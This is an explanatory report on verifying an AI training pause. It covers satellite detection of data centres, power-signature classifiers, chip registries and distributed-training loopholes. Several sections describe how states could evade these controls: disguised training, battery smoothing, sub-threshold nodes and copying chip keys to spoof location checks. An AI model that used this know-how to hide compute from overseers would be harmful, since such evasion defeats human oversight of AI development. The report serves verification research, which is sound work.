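The table's running times are based on the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, which is half its speed with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which would halve every running time in the table at the same utilisation. On Google's 2028 hardware, 10,000 H100-equivalents could then finish the run in two years with less than 5 MW of IT power.

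### Signs of an undeclared site

Construction is the earliest sign a satellite can detect. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers ten metres, enough to show cleared land and large buildings. The Federation of American Scientists used these and sharper commercial images to follow construction of a 100 MW data centre on a site of about 100,000 square metres in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations. The steel was still only nearing completion in August, so the report was premature unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures".

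In satellite images with ten-metre resolution, a large data centre looks much like a large warehouse. At 50 centimetres, analysts can usually tell them apart, because a warehouse has trucks and loading bays around its edges and a data centre has electrical and cooling equipment. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. A small cluster may have none of these visible features, since its operator can put it in an existing building in a city.

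Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, although xAI reportedly built the first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Even that is longer than the three-month interim deal, so a covert run during the deal would almost certainly use a building that was finished or nearly finished when the deal began. Monitors would therefore learn more from images taken before the deal than from new ones. Over a pause of several years, new construction would become a concern.

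Cooling equipment is the most informative sign, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kW, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary server rack. Fans inside the building cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump it out in liquid and release it through chillers or cooling towers, which usually stand beside the hall or on its roof. Cooling towers have fans several feet across, but the smaller fans on air-cooled chillers show up clearly only in images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less.

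Analysts can estimate a site's power from this equipment. Epoch AI multiplies the number of cooling units by the estimated capacity of each, then divides by an allowance for heat that does not come from the computers. At one building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Other heavy industry also uses cooling towers, so analysts look for rows of backup generators and a substation alongside them. The method can miss Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious outside fans but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

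Infrared instruments can reveal a site by its heat even when a roof or camouflage hides it from ordinary cameras. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, but they neither test it nor estimate the smallest site it could find. A rough calculation suggests that large sites should stand out. At full power, the Ajman data centre would release about 1,000 watts per square metre of its site, roughly what strong midday sun delivers. But most of that heat leaves in moving air or water vapour, so how bright the site looks in infrared depends on the cooling design. Steelworks, power stations and cryptocurrency mines also give off a lot of heat. For a known site, thermal images are useful mainly for showing whether it is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone images for this, but a government could hardly fly drones over a rival's territory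 without permission.

Power equipment also helps show how much electricity a large site can use. In the United States, a substation usually looks like a grey slab covered with transformers and metal frames, but in China and the Gulf it is often inside a building. At Colossus, the local utility published a capacity of 150 MW for one new substation. The Federation of American Scientists inferred another 150 MW from a second substation of similar size, and the utility's later figures agreed. Some operators generate their own power with gas turbines, whose exhaust stacks are easy to count from above. Aerial photographs of Colossus in April 2025 showed 35 turbines, although xAI's permits covered only 15. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra ones. Any large factory may have a substation or turbines, so this equipment doesn't show what a site uses the power for.

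National electricity figures are too coarse to reveal a single site. Epoch AI equates 30 GW with about 2.5 per cent of China's average power generation, so a 150 MW site would use about one part in 8,000 of that generation. Economists have used gaps between electricity use and reported growth to question China's economic statistics, but those gaps were far larger. Finding one data centre requires readings from the local grid, which a rival government would probably have to steal. Wasil and colleagues think a reasonably accurate measurement of the energy reaching a site could be used to estimate roughly how many operations it performed, though perhaps only well enough to expose large violations.

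Buying the equipment leaves records too. Customs data might show a sudden rise in imports of AI chips to a region whose declared data centres do not need them, and banks could report unusually large purchases. A $4.5 billion site for 100,000 H100-equivalents would stand out for most companies but look ordinary for an expanding cloud provider. A state can also buy chips from its own manufacturers or reuse old ones, in which case nothing crosses a border. Horinger, for example, runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tracking chips from the factory, a separate method, may work better against such a state.

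Lawful AI data centres show all these signs too. An analyst who finds halls, chillers and a substation has probably found a data centre, but only a list of declared sites can show whether it is undeclared. A good declaration system makes satellites much more useful, because any site that looks like an AI data centre but is missing from the list is suspect. Without declarations, analysts would have to investigate every large data centre in the country, including military ones that its government has other reasons to keep secret.

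### Epoch AI's survey as a public test

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the best public test of these methods in late 2025. The Hub is a database of large AI data centres, with estimates of each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, permits or social media. They then find the exact location on satellite images, identify the equipment and follow its installation.

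A vague clue is sometimes enough to find a data centre. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While examining a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centres with no known location and better suited to tracking construction at a known site.

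The power estimates are fairly accurate. When Epoch AI compared its results with other figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of those figures. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. It expects 80 per cent of its IT-power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the model using some of the same reference data. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size.

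Estimates of computing capacity are less certain than those of power, because satellites cannot identify the chips inside a data centre. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner has been buying. If analysts could not tell hardware like Huawei's from hardware like Colossus 2's, the same 170 MW could power 81,000 H100-equivalents or about 200,000. Capacity also overstates use, since the sites in the database typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average.

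The database's coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025 it had 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026. The latest estimate, for 6 November 2026, is 45 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 78 per cent. The database now has 96 sites with a total of 15.1 GW of IT power, averaging about 157 MW. A site for the 146-day run would be about average in size.

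The survey misses many times the computing power that one covert run would need. Even if coverage were 78 per cent and the world's stock had not grown since late 2025, the remaining 22 per cent would be about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 33 simultaneous runs on 100,000 chips each. Most of it is probably in ordinary commercial use at places the researchers have not yet examined.

The 45 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance that an intelligence service would find a covert site. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and most of the sites it covers are American. Its budget is also small by the standards of a state, whose agencies may have better satellites, intercepted communications, stolen grid data and informants. Coverage tripled within a year as the project expanded, which suggests that the researchers' workload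 had limited the earlier figure more than their instruments had.

The survey may also overstate what outsiders can do, because hardly any of its sites are secret. Most have an owner who applied for permits, spoke to reporters or announced the project to investors, whereas a covert site would try to leave no public record. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that some sites will still be too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases, and that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. The survey's coverage therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the detection rate for hidden sites, which only a blind search could measure.

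This helps to explain why experts disagree about whether a state could hide a data centre. Epoch AI thinks a gigawatt-scale project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was, because it takes thousands of people to build and its cooling equipment is so large. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that covert data centres may be hard to detect, since a well-resourced state might divide a run among many sites, and recommend concentrating on chips instead. The two views are compatible because they concern sites of different sizes. A 750 MW site would be among the largest in the world and hard to overlook, while a 15 MW site would be well below the 50 to 100 MW at which the Federation of American Scientists begins to call a data centre hyperscale.

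### Training and serving at a known site

After finding a data centre, analysts still have to learn what it is doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that satellites and intelligence can show the broad shape of another state's computing and power infrastructure but do not reliably reveal its computations. A finished data centre changes little on the outside, and cars in the car park show only that staff are at work. Average heat or power use would not distinguish training from serving users.

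The rhythm of power use is more revealing. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results before the next step. Power use rises during the calculation and drops during the exchange, typically about once a second. Chips that serve users handle requests that arrive and finish at different times, so their power use fluctuates without a steady rhythm. The swings from training are large enough that grid and data-centre operators treat them as an engineering problem.

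Could a single meter on a data centre's main power cable pick up this beat? Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the question. The main difficulty is that the beat drifts, for instance when a slow chip holds up the others, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency loses it. Kimpson and colleagues divided each five-minute reading into overlapping 16-second frames and calculated the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second in each frame. They then searched for the path through the frames with the highest score:

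V = (1/n) × max [ Σ L(j, k_j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

Here n is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency band the path occupies in frame j, and L(j, k_j) is the logarithm of that band's strength relative to the typical band in the same frame. The second sum penalises jumps between frequencies, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A drifting beat gets a high score because the path can follow it with little penalty. Random fluctuations score lower because following the strongest one in each frame requires many jumps. The alarm threshold is set so that only 1 per cent of simulated data centres without a large training run would exceed it.

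When the operator did not try to hide, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, even with strong drift. A fixed-frequency test found 98 per cent of runs with a perfectly steady beat but only 23 per cent with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so a billing meter that recorded hourly totals would not work. A more serious weakness is that all the power data came from a model, and no one in this study compared readings from the chips of a real data centre with readings from its main cable. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also cause false alarms, because the method detects only the beat.

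Researchers have taken measurements from real chips, but from much closer to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models during training and inference and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A statistical classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

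*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead uses chips' own measurements of power, temperature, memory use and the like. The data covered 93 training tasks, 59 of them disguised, 40 inference tasks and 19 others. Average accuracy was 98.2 per cent. This method needs no new equipment, but the operator's own software reads the measurements, so a dishonest operator could forge them or replay old ones. The verifier's own probe would avoid this problem, but somebody has to install it and prevent tampering.

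All of these readings are taken on site. The probe and the chip's own measurements require access to the machines, and installing a meter on the main cable requires the operator's consent or a treaty right. Because the swings spread into the grid, a sensitive instrument on a distant power line might detect them, but nobody has shown this for a real site. Outside classification is therefore closer to on-site inspection than to national technical means.

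Network traffic is less well studied. MIRI's *Summary* suggests combining power and network activity to classify what chips are doing, but reports no measurements. When a run takes place inside one building, the heavy traffic between chips never reaches the cables that leave the site. A data centre that claimed to serve millions of users but exchanged almost no data with the outside would look suspicious, but text needs so little bandwidth that an operator could easily generate the expected traffic. Limiting bandwidth is probably more useful than monitoring it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside that could carry text but not support efficient large-scale training. Inspectors would need access to set this up.

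### Why reference samples help

Most classifiers learn from examples of both permitted and forbidden work. They may fail on different chips, or on a disguise missing from the examples. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubted that power readings alone could classify the work of a state determined to cheat, but thought the task might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code. Inspectors could run the permitted work on the operator's own machines and record what it looks like. They would then look for anything that differed from the recordings, without having to predict how the operator might cheat.

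Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, serving a model or training one, then fitted a detector using only the recordings of permitted work. In a separate day of recordings, he hid 188 short episodes of training among normal serving. The detector found all of them, half within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It also flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows in which training was disguised in one of five ways.

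One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for one chip. If the same rate held independently for each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large run would set off thousands at once, but nobody has tested this on a whole cluster. The model in Kimpson's experiment was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

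The method depends on honest and complete reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, which inspectors would notice at once. A reference that secretly included some training was more dangerous, because the detector could then miss hidden training while raising no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors can guard against this by running a known training task and checking that the alarm sounds. This check could still miss the problem, because in one case the detector recognised openly run training but no longer detected a disguised form. Reference recordings therefore need supervision, and inspectors would presumably have to make new ones whenever the operator changed its models or software.

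### What disguise does to the results

An operator can try to make training look like serving by changing its timing, mixing it with permitted work or smoothing its power draw. Classifiers are usually less accurate on disguises that were not among their training examples. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to about 43 per cent in the hardest case. Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of four disguises and tested their classifier on each disguise after training it with examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three disguises but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the drop in power during each update raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

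That recovery is encouraging, but the researchers designed the rule after seeing the disguise it had to defeat. A state could study the published detector and adapt to it, and Kimpson did not test an operator who did that. The high detection rates therefore apply to disguises researchers have thought of so far. They do not measure how well the same instruments would work after both sides had adapted several times.

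Disguising a training run slows it down, however. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. If the same losses applied to the 146-day run on 100,000 chips, it would take between about 200 and 475 days. In the simulated data centre, only one of eight disguises worked against the power meter. Its strongest version concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but over a whole day Kimpson and colleagues still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs, with one false alarm per thousand honest ones. In small-scale experiments, the disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computation for the same result. A run slowed this much would not finish during a three-month pause unless the operator had far more than 100,000 chips, but it could easily finish during a pause of several years.

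A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could also level out the swings in power draw completely, and Kimpson and colleagues did not model one. Finding a battery would not prove an intention to cheat, because smoothing the load also protects the grid. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI has identified a battery facility at Colossus 2. Inspectors could avoid the problem by placing meters between the battery and the chips, but this would require deeper access to the site.

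*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifiers work only while training and serving produce different patterns, and that those patterns may converge. Reinforcement learning already blurs the distinction. A model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights accordingly. Generating the answers is inference, and it can take up much of the running time. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every five-second training recording included at least one complete weight update, which is the event their method recognises best. If updates were minutes apart, most five-second recordings would contain none, and a monitor would have to watch continuously to catch them.

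## Counting chips, and training spread over many small sites

Power meters and current probes are useful only once someone has found the data centre. Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory onward than rely on searching for secret buildings.

Scher and Thiergart worry most that monitors may have to find quite small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and a state could put one in any of the roughly 500 data centres worldwide that already have more than 10 MW. Cooling equipment might reveal the cluster, but some H100s are air-cooled, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise any difference from an ordinary data centre. Clusters with the same computing power also get harder to find over time, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before.

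A search for buildings would also find many irrelevant ones. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity. Most sites above 5 MW held no AI chips, and some ran classified government networks that states would be reluctant to show inspectors. Tracking chips narrows the search, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart would still watch for construction, and they think a search for buildings might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods.

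### From the factory to the final count

Monitors first record how many AI chips each factory makes. They also track the lithography machines, so that nobody can equip a secret factory. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably prevent covert production for years. Monitors then compare the factories' output with sales and customs records to see who received the chips.

Owners list each chip and its location in a registry, which they update after every sale. Inspectors visit the declared sites and check a random sample. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, a sample of n chips will include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 95 per cent chance of finding one requires about 300 checks if 1 per cent of the chips are missing, and about 1,200 if 0.25 per cent are.

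Inspectors have to examine more than the serial number labels. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites a news investigation of smugglers who learned of a coming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and put the copies on other machines. Cameras and perimeter controls can help keep an operator from moving chips out between visits and bringing them back.

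A chip could also prove its location. A server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 km. An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. Measurements from several servers narrow down the position.

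The weak point is the key, which an operator could extract and copy to another machine. That machine would then respond from the declared site while the real chip trained a model somewhere else. H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a capable state. Designing and testing more secure chips would take at least two years, and replacing most of the world's stock would take more than a year after that.

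A quicker method would put existing chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor that handles the location check. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years for development and another for production and installation. But technicians need physical access to the chips to install the enclosure, so the method can track only chips that monitors have already found.

The final step is to reconcile the records:

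U = M − R − F

M is the number of chips ever made, R the number scrapped, F the number found in use or storage, and U the number unaccounted for.

| Step | What monitors can do remotely | What needs access or cooperation | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Estimate output roughly | Factory records and inspectors | Depends on access |
| Sales and customs | Use trade data, court cases and news reports | Sellers' and customs officers' records | Depends on access |
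| Registration | Very little | Honest reports from owners | Under a year |
| Inspection | Nothing | Entry to each site | Possible at once |
| Location checks | Measure replies, once the equipment is in place | Chip makers, or access for installers | At least two years |
| Reconciliation | Do the arithmetic | All the data above | As soon as the data exist |

Chip tracking therefore avoids much of the difficulty of remote detection by relying on cooperation. Without it, outsiders can only estimate each term in the equation, and every error in those estimates carries over into U.

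### What the missing chips mean

Plan A assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Its supporters say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. If monitors tracked that share, U would be 2 million. Plan A also includes a hypothetical covert Chinese project, built under a hydroelectric dam, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.25 per cent of the world total, so the untracked 1 per cent could hold four projects of that size.

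The cheating in the scenario is rather small compared with the AI Futures Project's own forecast, which a reader quotes in a discussion under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. The forecast assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out Plan A's policies. Under those assumptions, the group sees an 80 per cent chance that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

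With a world total of 200 million, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median is 1.5 million, three times the size of the project in the scenario, although the post's author notes that this figure does not yet account for detection. The author also says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

Finding 2 million chips missing would not show that anyone had hidden them. Some would be in small offices and university laboratories, and others would never have existed except as counting errors. A 1 per cent error in the production figures would add or remove 2 million. Owners could also keep chips that they had reported as scrapped. If they retired 5 per cent of the stock each year, they would report 10 million H100-equivalents as scrapped, and keeping one in twenty of those would supply enough for the covert project.

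Monitors can learn more from where the missing chips were last recorded than from how many are missing. If two million were missing across a hundred countries, most would probably be bookkeeping errors, but the same number missing from three large purchases by one state's contractors would justify an inspection.

Tracking new chips would be easier than finding old ones. Epoch AI's estimates imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To reach Plan A's 200 million three years later, the stock would have to double about every eleven months. So roughly nine-tenths of the 2029 total would be chips made after 2025, which monitors could in principle follow from the factory if they started early enough. The older tenth would still be enough for 40 covert projects of the size in the scenario, and no central register lists those chips.

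### Smuggling and Chinese production

American export controls give some idea of how many chips can escape a count. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many arrived anyway. One method adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted, then corrects for false allegations and undetected cases. Another multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

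The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. It is twelve times the share that Plan A gives its covert project, and about twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison overstates the gap with Plan A in one respect, because the smugglers faced no worldwide registry and supplied many separate buyers, so no single project had all the chips. But it understates the gap in another, because most smugglers were private dealers, whereas a government that cheated could also falsify its own register.

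Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is an example of reconciliation, which compares the chips a company acquired with the chips found at its sites. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, so more than a third were missing. The count did not show where the missing chips were, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

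The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists detected about a quarter of it, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The central figure is a reasonable guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. A treaty regime with factory inspections should detect more than reporters and prosecutors do, although nobody has yet shown how much more.

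Estimates of China's total are no more precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates. One analyst added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Another estimated how much computing Chinese models would need for training and use. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude. A covert project using 500,000 H100-equivalents would be less than a fifth of that total, well within the uncertainty.

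Outside monitors could count chips made in China only if Beijing let them inspect the factories. These chips have played a small part in training so far. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, found that developers had used them for only two of 22 notable models made exclusively in China. But a country preparing to hide a run for years would have good reason to use its own chips, even though they are less efficient.

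Domestic production is also hard to separate from foreign supply. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain over two million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of chips) from TSMC. Huawei also stockpiled about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. TSMC's production records could have been accurate except for the customers' names. Monitors who started counting finished chips in China today would also have to find out how many dies and how much memory were already in storage.

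### One model trained at many sites

Distributed training weakens any search for one large building or power supply. Developers usually copy the model to many small clusters, called nodes, and give each one different training data. Every node calculates how the weights should change, the nodes combine their results, and each continues with the updated model.

The difficulty is the amount of data they have to exchange. Let H be the number of training steps between exchanges, s the time for one step, D the amount of data exchanged and B the speed of the connection. If the chips wait during each exchange, they spend this share of their time calculating:

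Hs / (Hs + D/B)

Suppose a model has 50 billion weights and each takes two bytes, so D is 100 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit a second needs 800 seconds to transfer this. If a step takes 10 seconds and the nodes exchange results after every step, the chips work only about 1 per cent of the time. If they exchange results every 500 steps, the chips work 86 per cent of the time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may need more computation to get an equally good model.

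Developers already use parts of this approach on a large scale. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several data centres, connecting groups of 4,096 chips through its own fast network, which is much easier than using ordinary internet connections. Scher and Thiergart reviewed the field in 2024 and found that methods needing much less communication had worked mainly in small academic experiments, but they still expected states to be able to use them at a tolerable cost.

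They give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres of 5,000 chips each. If splitting the run raised its cost by 30 per cent, that would deter a company trying to save money but would hardly deter a state trying to break a treaty. Satellite analysts would have to find 20 ordinary-looking sites instead of one that draws more than 100 MW.

Dividing the chips among many sites does not reduce the number needed, so the 100,000 would still be missing from the central count. This is the best argument for chip accounting. But if the rules exempt small clusters, an operator can spread the chips among sites that nobody has to declare. Scher and Thiergart also mention that an operator could pool gaming chips from ordinary computers. They think whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice an attempt to collect so many, but monitoring those chips would intrude on the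 privacy of millions of people.

### MIRI's simulator and the memory limit

MIRI's draft treaty originally required registration of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network, so the draft already prohibited secret distributed training. But an evader could divide thousands of chips into nodes below the limit, and if inspectors found one node, its owner could deny that it belonged to a larger network.

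MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, published on 9 April 2026, examines this loophole. A researcher reviewed the literature on distributed training and built a simulator of networks with many nodes. The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to larger runs that nobody has tried. It includes networks where groups of nodes exchange results at different levels, and networks where each node holds only part of a model.

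As a result, MIRI added a memory limit. A cluster must now be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing power is below the old limit. The new limit is stricter for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same rated speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an unregistered node could contain 16 H200s under the old rule but only nine under the new one.

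Memory also limits the size of the model a node can train. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight because it stores other numbers besides the weights. At that rate, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for a model with 80 billion weights. Developers can split a larger model between nodes, but the nodes then have to exchange intermediate results during every training step, which is slow over the internet.

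According to MIRI, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and raises the number of nodes needed fivefold. Both figures come from simulations. MIRI's post summarises a fuller report, which it described in April as forthcoming. The post gives the two ratios without the underlying costs or error margins. An independent team would need the model sizes, connection speeds and assumed losses to check the ratios.

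Doubling the cost would not stop a rich state. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should aim to make a violation more than a hundred times as slow or expensive, though they think weaker measures can be useful in combination. The larger number of nodes may matter more than the money. If each node had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure, a network of 6,000 would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one being discovered. With 30,000 nodes, the chance would be 95 per cent.

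MIRI expects an illegal network to need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and counts on whistleblowers and challenge inspections to expose it. But finding one node would not necessarily reveal the others, since the operator could disguise the traffic between sites or add misleading traffic. A node of 16 H100s draws only about as much power as 20 American homes, so discovery would depend on people, purchases and connections between nodes rather than power use.

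### Could a small covert project keep up?

Plan A says that a covert project using the missing chips would be too slow to matter. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development, and the covert project would have one two-hundredth as many. One Plan A author argues that computing power drives progress, so such a small project would keep falling further behind the lawful ones.

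Critics reply that a covert project can copy good ideas without chips. In *AI 2040*, governments make all AI research public, which would give the project access to all lawful discoveries. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* adds that the project could also recreate methods that everyone else had agreed to ban. The author accepts that algorithms spread but points out that computing power does not. Plan A therefore lets capabilities rise mainly through more computing power and heavily restricts algorithmic progress.

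Competition between the United States and China offers a partial test. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites an IFP analysis estimating that the same disadvantage would put China 13 months behind without distillation, which closes about half of that gap. Heffernan only summarizes the analysis, though it may be sound.

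If the delay grows with the logarithm of the disadvantage, the covert project's 200-fold disadvantage would put it about 25 months behind. If the project copied as successfully as Chinese companies do, it would be a little over a year behind. These estimates extrapolate from a comparison of two countries to a single project with far less computing power, so the true delay could be much longer. They still support Plan A's claim that a covert project would not overtake a frontier that was still advancing.

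During a pause the frontier stops advancing, so a cheating state that took part in frontier development only has to improve on its own best lawful model. If training stopped at about the 2026 level, 500,000 H100-equivalents running for a year could complete a training run about twelve times the size of Grok 4's.

A later halt would raise the amount of computation a covert project needs to match the last lawful model, but better algorithms could reduce that amount during the halt. Suppose the last lawful model had taken 10 million H100-equivalents six months to train. With unchanged methods, a project with 500,000 would need ten years to do the same computation. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold a year. If the project gained from improvements at that rate throughout, it would need only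 about two years and three months. If the reduction were 1.5-fold a year, it would need about four years, still less than the five-year halt in Plan A.

The speed at which algorithms would improve during a pause therefore matters more than whether a covert project could match the rest of the world's chips. The threefold estimate comes from a period of open competition and rapidly growing computing power. A secret team would have far fewer chips for experiments, which might slow progress, and limits on research might slow it further. But if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, monitors who could safely overlook 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first year could overlook only about 170,000 in the second and 56,000 in the third. With a world stock of 200 million, they would have to track more than 99.97 per cent of it by the third year.

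## Checking a pause before remote detection exists

At the start of a pause, monitors would have to rely on intelligence services, whistleblowers and, if the other side agreed, inspectors, because they would have no complete chip register and no proven way to tell training from inference remotely. If these methods could hold rivals to even a short pause, the argument for pausing first would not be circular, since the pause would not depend on the remote detection it is meant to develop.

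Checking a short pause would not require finding every hidden chip. Suppose a state switches off 95 per cent of its AI computing power and secretly trains on the other 5 per cent. Even if this goes unnoticed, the pause has cut the state's training capacity twentyfold. But 5 per cent of China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be 140,000, enough to complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about 104 days. A three-month pause would end just before the run finished, but a one-year pause would leave plenty of time for it. Early checks therefore have to show that the large known clusters have stopped, and make a large hidden one risky to operate.

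### Spies, informants and inspectors

Intelligence services can start at once because they need nobody's permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* distinguishes monitoring known organisations from searching for unknown ones. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a service could list them, intercept messages and watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals. An unknown project is harder to find, since only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal analysis for specialists, puts the median error of past intelligence estimates of hidden tanks, warheads and similar assets at 15 per cent. Its author expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but thinks it would be hard to know whether China had diverted 5 per cent of its computing power.

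Intelligence is also hard to share. Baker and colleagues note that third parties have trouble checking it, and a government that published an informant's report could expose the informant. The evidence might convince a president to resume training but fail to persuade allies to impose sanctions.

A government can open a channel for whistleblowers almost as quickly. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people inside a secret state project, asylum for their families might matter more than money. The chance of exposure depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. If each insider had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it during the halt, a project with 1,000 insiders would have a 63 per cent chance of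 exposure, and one with 100 insiders about 10 per cent. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, so whistleblowers would be less useful in a later pause.

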